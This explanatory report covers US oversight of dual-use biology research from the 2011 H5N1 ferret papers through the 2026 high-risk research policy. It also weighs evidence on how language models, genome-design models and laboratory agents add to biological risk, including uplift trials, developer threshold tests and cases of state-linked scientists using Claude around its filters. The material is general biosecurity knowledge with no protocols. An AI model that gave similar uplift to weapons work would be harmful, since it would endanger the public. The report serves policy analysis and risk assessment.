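# Dual-Use Research Oversight and AI-Enabled Biology: Gaps, Emergency Powers and Compulsion of Companies

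## How dual-use biology came to be overseen

Dual-use research is scientific work with a legitimate purpose whose results could also help someone do harm. The term "dual-use" comes from arms control, where it describes civilian technology with military uses. In biology, the National Research Council observed in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) that some of the methods that produce live vaccines could also serve a weapons programme. Much of biology is dual-use in this broad sense, and governments leave most of it alone. They concentrate on a narrower class, which US policy from 2012 to 2026 called dual-use research of concern, or DURC. This is life-science research whose results someone could misuse, with little or no further work, to cause serious harm to people, animals, crops or national security.

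The American rules for dual-use research developed over about fifty years, often in response to particular scares. A scare about bird flu shaped them most.

### The H5N1 dispute

In late 2011 the journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers from two research teams that had made forms of H5N1 avian influenza able to pass through the air between ferrets, which commonly stand in for humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded the work. H5N1 was devastating bird populations but seldom infected people, and it had shown no sustained spread between them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 laboratory-confirmed human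 cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal, though some virologists thought the true death rate was much lower because mild cases went uncounted.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what should happen to the papers. The board had no legal power over publication, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). It recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details that would let a malicious reader repeat the work, because it judged that full publication would do more harm than good. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, said he recognised the motive, but he also held that public health depended on access to the full details of influenza research, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The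 journals agreed in principle to omit these details if the government found a way to give them to people with a legitimate need.

That never happened. Kawaoka and Fouchier presented further data on how the virus was evolving in the wild. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the data had clarified the threat. In March 2012 NSABB reversed its position, recommending publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6 (NSABB 2012).

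Supporters of publication could argue that knowing which mutations matter helps experts judge new strains and choose vaccines to stockpile. Opponents could answer that the same knowledge would help anyone trying to start a pandemic. But the experiments were already over by the time of this argument, and the only decision left was who could read about them. No general US policy had required anyone to weigh the danger of making a pandemic-capable virus before the work was funded. In January 2012, the researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year.

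### From Asilomar to the Fink report

Biologists had restrained themselves before. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the safety of combining DNA from different species, and in 1976 NIH turned the outcome into guidelines for the research it sponsored. Local panels called Institutional Biosafety Committees now review such experiments. An institution that accepts NIH grants for this research must follow the guidelines even in projects that NIH does not fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). NIH later dropped most of the early restrictions because nobody had reported a case of disease from a recombinant microbe. The main worry in those decades was accidental exposure or release. The National Research Council found that, until the mid-1990s, US rules concentrated on keeping hazardous organisms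 away from the public and the environment.

Deliberate misuse became a central concern after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002 Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, the basis of today's Federal Select Agent Program. The Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Agriculture keep lists of "select agents", which are organisms and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register, whoever funds the work. Registered organisations must also draw up plans for safety, security and incidents, which the programme reviews, and violators face civil fines. In 2023 the programme had 8,599 people and 226 organisations registered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

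The National Research Council's 2004 study, usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, dealt with knowledge, which a list of organisms does not control. His committee thought it futile to restrict access to dangerous pathogens and techniques the way governments restrict access to fissile material, because the skills and equipment had already spread around the world. It proposed instead that the biosafety committees at some 400 US institutions approve seven kinds of "experiments of concern" in advance, such as making an infectious agent more lethal or making a vaccine ineffective. The report also called for a national advisory board, which became the NSABB. In 2007 that board defined DURC and recommended a review process for it, but the government had still not adopted one when the ferret papers arrived.

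### Policies after 2012

The 2012 DURC policy, issued shortly after the board's March 2012 vote, required federal agencies to look for proposals that combined any of 15 listed agents with any of seven experimental effects, such as increased transmissibility. If a proposal also met the definition of DURC, the agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan to reduce the risks, and it could decline to fund the work. A companion policy in 2014 set out the duties of the institutions receiving the money. Either policy would have applied to the H5N1 experiments. Epstein objects that the policies held work capable of starting a pandemic to no higher standard than DURC with far smaller consequences.

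Accidents at government laboratories then prompted the government to act. In 2014, federal laboratories disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax samples in place of inactivated ones, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu culture with H5N1. That October, the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route.

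The pause ended with a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) outlined it in January 2017, and HHS adopted it in December. It required a review above the level of the funding agency for work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The requirement depended on an experiment's expected result, so the starting pathogen did not have to infect humans or appear on any list.

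In seven years HHS reviewed only four proposals under this framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and refused the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. The difference may be because several respondents worked at the same place, because some misunderstood the definition, or because most of the relevant work never reached the reviewers. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct.

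The definition of "gain of function" also caused public disputes. Biologists use the term for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but after 2011 it became shorthand for experiments like the ferret work. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious-disease institute, argued angrily over whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Paul used the term for work that made a virus more pathogenic, while Fauci used it for work that required P3CO review. In December 2022 Congress told OSTP to set a single government-wide policy for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Congress limited the law to federally funded work, although it could have covered all such research, whoever paid for it.

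### The unified policy of May 2024

OSTP issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* on 6 May 2024, merging the DURC policies and the 2017 framework. The policy divided the research it covered into two categories. A project had to meet all three tests in a column to fall within that category, and a project that met both sets counted as Category 2.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
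|---|---|---|
| Agent | Every select agent, all pathogens in NIH's highest risk group, and most in the group below | A pathogen with pandemic potential, or any pathogen whose planned modification would probably give it that potential |
| Expected outcome | Any of nine, including greater virulence, resistance to treatment, or harder detection | Greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or work with an extinct or previously enhanced pandemic pathogen |
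| Risk | The results could be directly misused (DURC) | The resulting pathogen may significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security |
| Federal review | Funding agency | Department-level panel, then funding agency |

The principal investigator, the scientist leading the project, first had to judge whether the work might fall in either category. An institutional committee of at least five members checked that judgement, assessed risks and benefits, and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The experiments could not start until the funding agency approved the plan. Category 2 proposals also went to a panel of officials from outside the funding agency's chain of command, with expertise in fields including biosafety, law enforcement and ethics. An institution that ignored the rules could lose federal money for the project and for its other life-science research. An emergency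 clause let a department head suspend the reviews for 180 days at a time if an outbreak made research on some agent urgent.

The policy's voluntary guidance included a paragraph on in silico research, which is done entirely on computers. The U.S. government acknowledged that computational models, including those using AI, could contribute to dual-use knowledge and products. It encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, regardless of funding, if the resulting models could directly help someone design a new agent or toxin, or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (the Category 2 concern). Institutions were to consider whether such research should go ahead and how to share its results and datasets responsibly.

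None of this was binding. The U.S. government wrote in its guidance on the policy that "the scope of the Policy does not cover in silico research". Its example of a worrying tool was one built to predict which genetic changes would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping immunity. Researchers developing such a tool could consult their funder and might choose to publish in full, in part or not at all. The policy's definition of the life sciences included bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, but software fell outside its scope because both categories required a biological agent. A biological agent meant a microorganism, toxin or infectious material, or a component of one, able to cause disease or other harm.

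Epstein found a related gap in laboratory oversight. Category 2 covered modified pathogens and revived extinct ones, but its wording missed a pandemic pathogen built from scratch, which AI design tools might eventually make possible. He also regretted the loss of a 2017 rule he calls "No Blue Sky", which barred the use of federal money to create a pathogen unless it was a credible source of a future human pandemic. Without it, a researcher could propose an organism that nature would probably never produce and justify the project by the fundamental knowledge it might yield. The newer policy still required benefits to justify risks, so a careful reviewer might still reject the project, but this would depend on the reviewer's judgement, whereas the 2017 rule had required it.

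The people who would have had to apply the policy had more practical concerns. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but found its terms so vague that two institutions could read the same rule in opposite ways. They also feared that research would move to places the policy did not cover. The participants were invited and are not a representative sample, but the system depends on people in roles like theirs.

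On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced it.

### Three levers

These successive policies rely on only three ways of making scientists comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the American system as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, with no overarching statute on laboratory safety and security.

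Oversight relies mostly on conditions attached to federal grants. The NIH Guidelines, the DURC policies, the 2017 framework and the 2024 policy all depend on them, as did a 2024 framework for checking orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies can write such conditions quickly because they usually don't need a new law to do so. The threat of losing all federal research money is serious for a university but has no effect on a company that receives none. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector.

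The licensing rules for listed agents also apply to those companies. Of the mechanisms in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a survey of federal research oversight, only the Select Agent Program depends on neither federal funding nor voluntary compliance. It binds everyone who holds a listed organism, but does not cover someone who has only a design for an unlisted one.

Voluntary norms cover the rest. The influenza researchers paused their work voluntarily, and the journals were willing to cut the papers. The 2024 policy also relied on voluntary restraint for in silico research and for organisations without federal funding, which it "strongly encouraged" to set up their own reviews. Norms can cover any work, including work nobody has thought to regulate, but they work only as long as the people concerned agree with them. Epstein points out that the government would need new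 legislation, or new regulations under an existing statute, to make them binding on privately funded researchers.

### Four assumptions

The rules also rest on four assumptions about dangerous research: the danger lies in a physical agent, the researcher belongs to an institution, the government funds the work, and a human plans the experiment. These assumptions were reasonable for virology in 2012, but newer technology makes each of them less reliable.

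Batalis divides the path to a biological hazard into a planning and design phase, on paper or on a screen, and a physical phase, in which someone makes the hazard. The binding rules mostly apply once someone starts or plans the physical phase. Biological AI models belong to the design phase. They are trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training or running such a model requires no pathogen, so there may be nothing for a select-agent licence to cover.

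Institutional review depends on researchers having an employer with a review committee. People who have neither can still use frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A member of the public can ask these models about biology from home. The companies that train them are mostly private businesses that do not rely on research grants to build their products, so grant conditions do not apply to them either.

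The least visible of the four assumptions is that humans plan the research. The 2024 policy covered outcomes that were "reasonably anticipated", meaning that people with relevant expertise would expect them with more than trivial likelihood. If a project unexpectedly strayed into either category, the principal investigator had to stop and report it. Automated laboratories use robots and software to carry out experiments with little human handling. Cloud laboratories sell that service to customers who send instructions over the internet and get data back. When an AI model also chooses each experiment based on the last, the machines may perform a step before anyone has formed an expectation about it. The customer, the laboratory's owner and the model's developer each control part of the work, but the policy placed the duty to stop on a principal investigator, defined as the senior person seeking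 or receiving federal research money.

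## What AI adds to biological work, and how strong the evidence is

AI now contributes to biology in three ways that challenge the four assumptions behind older oversight. General-purpose language models can give beginners help that once came only from experts. Biological AI models let trained scientists design molecules, and now some small genomes, that they could not have worked out by hand. AI agents, models that use software or machines to carry out a series of steps, can run parts of an experiment in an automated laboratory. Researchers have studied these effects with different methods and on different people, so strong evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

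Researchers usually measure AI's effect on people as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Most studies give the comparison group internet access because so much biology is already public. A model that repeats a textbook provides no uplift to someone who could have found the textbook online.

### Novices with language models

Novices working at home with a chatbot have neither an institution nor a government grant, so two of the older assumptions do not hold for them. How much this matters depends on what they could achieve.

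A classroom exercise at MIT in 2023 added to the worry. Within an hour, chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine. Two controlled studies then found little effect. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement from GPT-4. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave some teams of mock attackers a language model and others only the internet, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. Both studies assessed plans on paper, and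 the models they used are now about three years old.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included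 irrelevant ones.

The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference, but the trial had little statistical power to detect one. Its designers had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without models and 40% with them. So few succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

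Other results from the trial suggest that the models may have helped modestly. In the cell culture task, keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for models of that generation.

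Three findings suggest why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written answer. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice may not know enough to notice such errors.

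Novices did far better with language models on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison with experts was somewhat uneven, because the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no language model. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

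Both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why uplift was so large in one and so small in the other. The likelier explanation is that one trial had participants answer questions about laboratory work, while the other had them do it.

That difference also affects how to interpret the best-known test in the field, the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in 2025. It asks about things that go wrong in virology laboratories. Test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list for each question, so guessing rarely works. Virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%, and the best model scored 43.8%, according to Chan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report that this model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists.

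However, whether models performed at expert level depended on the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reported scores for several of its models, which are now old, on two kinds of troubleshooting question. All of them beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test. But all of them scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs on 108 questions about errors in common laboratory protocols.

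Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested whether novices could plan an attack. Of the 527 participants in their study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 139 were assigned to biology. These 139 had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with a frontier model that had not yet been released, some used a search engine, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

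The model produced no material uplift in biology. Only the radiological plans improved enough to count. The standard was demanding, since the model had to raise a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The experts also gave low average estimates of the chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties, with one of the two panels putting it at 2.6%.

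### Biological models and new genomes

Biological AI models weaken the assumption that the danger lies in a physical agent, and many of them are easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. The analysis examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

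In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing AI tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins. The committee found that the tools could not design a new virus able to copy itself, and that the data to train one that could did not exist. Somebody would still have to make whatever the software designed, and the committee regarded this physical work as a major bottleneck.

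About six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute released a result that bears directly on the finding about viruses. Their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in August 2026. The team used two versions of Evo, a model trained on millions of genomes, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, a phage with 11 genes that biologists have studied for decades, and the host was a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Evo could produce genomes of this type only after further training on about 15,000 genomes from the same viral family. The team then generated thousands of candidates and used software to discard those that looked unworkable or too similar to known phages.

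The researchers selected 302 designs and built 285 of them. Sixteen produced working phages, or about one in 18. All 16 closely resembled natural phages, sharing 93.2% to 98.8% of their sequence with their nearest known relatives, and designs more similar to natural phages were more likely to work. Seven of the 16 picked up further mutations while the team was making or growing them, and some of these phages could not have survived without those mutations. Still, the model had clearly learned something about what makes a genome viable. Three of the five designs with the fewest protein-altering mutations worked, whereas the team would have expected about 2% to survive if the same number of mutations had been random.

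In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester called the work an important milestone and said the next challenge was scaling up to much larger genomes. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thought the safety risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because researchers must test the designs one by one in a laboratory, and few work.

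The phages show that one part of the National Academies' assessment is out of date, since a model can now write a complete viral genome that works. But it did so for one of the smallest and best-studied viruses, with a natural template to follow. Chan and colleagues know of no published study showing that a new human pathogen designed by AI works. Such a pathogen would need to multiply in people, spread between them and escape their immune systems, and these traits are much harder to test than a phage's effect on bacteria. A lab can see within hours whether a phage stops its bacteria growing, but no comparable test exists for how a virus would spread through a population.

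AI design of single molecules is further along. Chan and colleagues cite AI-designed proteins that bind their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods, and a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed within hours to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. A toxin can do less harm than a virus because it cannot spread from person to person, but it is also simpler to design. AI-redesigned toxins can also differ enough from known ones that the sequence checks suppliers run on DNA orders miss them.

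### Agents in the laboratory

The assumption that a human plans the experiment is becoming outdated more slowly. In most published examples, people choose the question and AI carries out part of the work. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a set of tests on which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. In three follow-up experiments, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble DNA, and the products had the expected sequences. CRISPR-GPT, a system for planning gene edits, guided junior researchers through successful experiments.

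More recent systems do more of the handling. BioMARS, a two-armed robot directed by AI agents, grew and maintained cells about as well as people do by hand. This is broadly the skill that 45% of the novices without models failed to master in the trial by Hong and colleagues. *LabApprentice* (November 2026) describes a laboratory system in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robot and its instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, worked at the bench and labelled every result.

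Protein engineering has gone furthest in removing people from the planning. Chan and colleagues describe systems in which a model proposes protein variants, machines build and test them, and the model learns from the results before proposing the next batch. People set the goal, but nobody needs to predict what each round will produce, although the 2024 policy assumed somebody would.

These systems could also reduce the need for manual skill, which was the main obstacle for novices in 2025. Hong and colleagues did not give their participants automated equipment, and they caution that their estimates may not hold for people who have it. But a robot has an owner, and somebody has to supply and maintain it, so a novice who wanted to use one would depend on other people who might ask questions.

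### Tests of the newest models

AI developers test frontier models for dangerous biological abilities before release and publish summaries in documents called system cards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts the results into two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

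Anthropic's recent models have reached CB-1, and the company is now less confident that they fall short of CB-2. At least a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. They found that it saved them meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, covers Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists who had no weapons expertise. In a trial built around a catastrophic scenario, no participant wrote a plan that graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model. The model tended to make plans too elaborate and had trouble distinguishing workable ideas from unworkable ones.

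In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 also fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold too, again with some uncertainty.

Outside reviewers have questioned whether the tests can still determine a model's risk. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 the reviewers could find dated from 28 May 2026, before either of those two models came out. They asked Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments. An outside assessment would be valuable because applying the threshold requires judgement, and the company making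 that judgement also sells the model.

How much a model appears to help can also depend on what it is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using the company's new Beam model and others using Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan should have. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. It was designed to measure what Beam adds to the tools people already have, which is a sensible question for a company deciding whether to release a model. But if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, each can find a small increase while the total help from AI keeps growing.

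### What Anthropic found on its own service

Tests can't show who actually tries to use AI for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence, and Anthropic said that to its knowledge no company had published such evidence before. The report presents five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support a weapons programme. All were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service.

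One group asked Claude for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked those requests, though Claude later helped edit related research documents. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals, a subject close to that of the 2011 ferret experiments. The filters restricted this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models had given mostly clerical help with data and planning.

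In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed to study the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system, and to weaken a virus by removing one of these genes. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, but some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

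Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

The company wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries. It did not take the cases as a sign that an attack aided by Claude was imminent, but it concluded that state-linked groups doing significant dual-use research want American models and go to some trouble to get them. It also argued that companies should offer their most capable biological tools only to vetted users, because filters cannot reliably detect intent in such technical work.

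Nobody outside the company can check most of this, and a search aimed at suspicious institutions can't show how common such research is among Claude's users generally. The cases are still informative because these users were scientists planning their own work, very different from the novices in the trials. Several had state support, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had the virus itself. These users were outside the United States, but otherwise they fit the assumptions behind American oversight fairly well.

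### How much the risk has grown

People who doubt that AI has made biological attacks much more likely usually begin by pointing out that a design has to be built and tested in a laboratory, and that this work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The National Academies made the first point in 2025, and the low completion rates that Hong and colleagues reported in 2026 support both.

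Others think the skill barrier is lower than it looks. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis for the claim that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice could still fail with accurate guidance, and the disagreement is largely about how much such guidance helps. The results of the trial by Hong and colleagues support each side in part. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. Making DNA constructs and producing virus proved harder than anyone had predicted. The skill barrier seems to be real, but the experts misjudged which steps would be hard.

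The age of the evidence is another source of disagreement. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research, and that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. This is a good reason to repeat the trial with newer models, but it does not show that the result would differ, since the 2025 models already had impressive test scores that did not carry over to laboratory work.

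Sceptics add, correctly, that a high test score does not show that someone could carry out an attack. Gupta and colleagues accept that nobody executed the plans in their study, but point out that no ethical experiment could, so direct proof could come only from an actual attack. Policy therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, which can understate or overstate the risk. Participants in a trial may use a model less skilfully than a determined attacker would. They may also face fewer practical obstacles, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where the organisers provided a working laboratory and its supplies.

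AI's contribution is most uncertain for people whose skill falls between novice and expert. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than a novice does, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and even a small improvement could matter a great deal in a well-funded state programme. Yet the best evidence comes from the largest trials, which studied novices, the people least able to act on what a model tells them. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill, and Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

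## Which AI-enabled work the 2026 US research policy covers

The United States now applies a single policy to its most dangerous federally funded biology research. OSTP approved the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July. Earlier policies mostly required extra review of risky experiments, but this one denies federal funding to some of them. It covers AI-designed organisms once someone plans to build them, but mostly does not cover the design work itself.

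### Executive Order 14292

The policy carries out Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. It gave OSTP 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2025 NIH told grant holders to review their ongoing projects. Under the notice, as quoted in University of Maine guidance, NIH would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research.

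OSTP's 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025, and the replacement policy came more than ten months later. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House's 2014 funding pause was narrower and temporary.

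### What the policy prohibits

ASPR, the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies, has published the full text. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it involves a biological agent, could have "significant negative societal consequences", and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
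2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues the agent infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
7. creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

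Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy's reception, says they could in theory threaten every living thing. It reports that no government has yet banned them by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. The last outcome on the list would include recreating the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic.

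The policy divides the research it covers into four categories, two of them about work abroad.

| Category | What it includes | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that could potentially lead to a listed outcome | Allowed after independent review to make sure it does not belong in the first category |
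| Research involving entities of concern | Life-science research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Life-science research that could reasonably threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

The boundary between the first two categories depends on probability. An outcome is "potential" if experts would expect it with more than trivial likelihood, and the ban begins at a "substantial risk". The policy sets no numerical threshold for either. A footnote adds that some of this research will help produce medical countermeasures and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm, so even the prohibition leaves room for judgement.

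The new policy has no list of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a move from a limited list to an approach centred on what the research could lead to. The change makes the policy better suited to AI-designed organisms, since a newly invented virus would not be on any list.

The 2026 policy may also close a gap that Epstein found in the 2024 policy, which did not cover a pandemic pathogen built from scratch. Six of the seven outcomes describe a change to an agent, so they are hard to apply to a virus with no natural parent to compare it with. However, the policy's passage on computational research refers to plans to "create or modify" an agent, which suggests that the government meant to include new ones.

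The definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living organism. Taken literally, that covers the phages that King and colleagues designed with AI, because they kill bacteria. The ban would still not apply to them, since nobody expects them to damage society. Much of the policy's scope therefore depends on the test of societal consequences, which researchers must apply before they have built anything.

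### Who reviews the research

Before applying for funding, the principal investigator must decide whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research and confirm the answer in writing. The institution needs a review committee of at least five experts and an official who certifies that every application is truthful. If the work might belong in the reviewable category, the investigator and the committee prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding it, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must alter the experiments so that they do not become dangerous gain-of-function research, which is not allowed even under tight containment.

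The proposal then goes to a single federal panel, the independent third-party review body. Its members are officials and outside specialists in fields such as microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the funding agency then decides. Agency heads can request a review within 30 days if the work's potential benefits exceed its risks and the work is either necessary because of a declared health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security.

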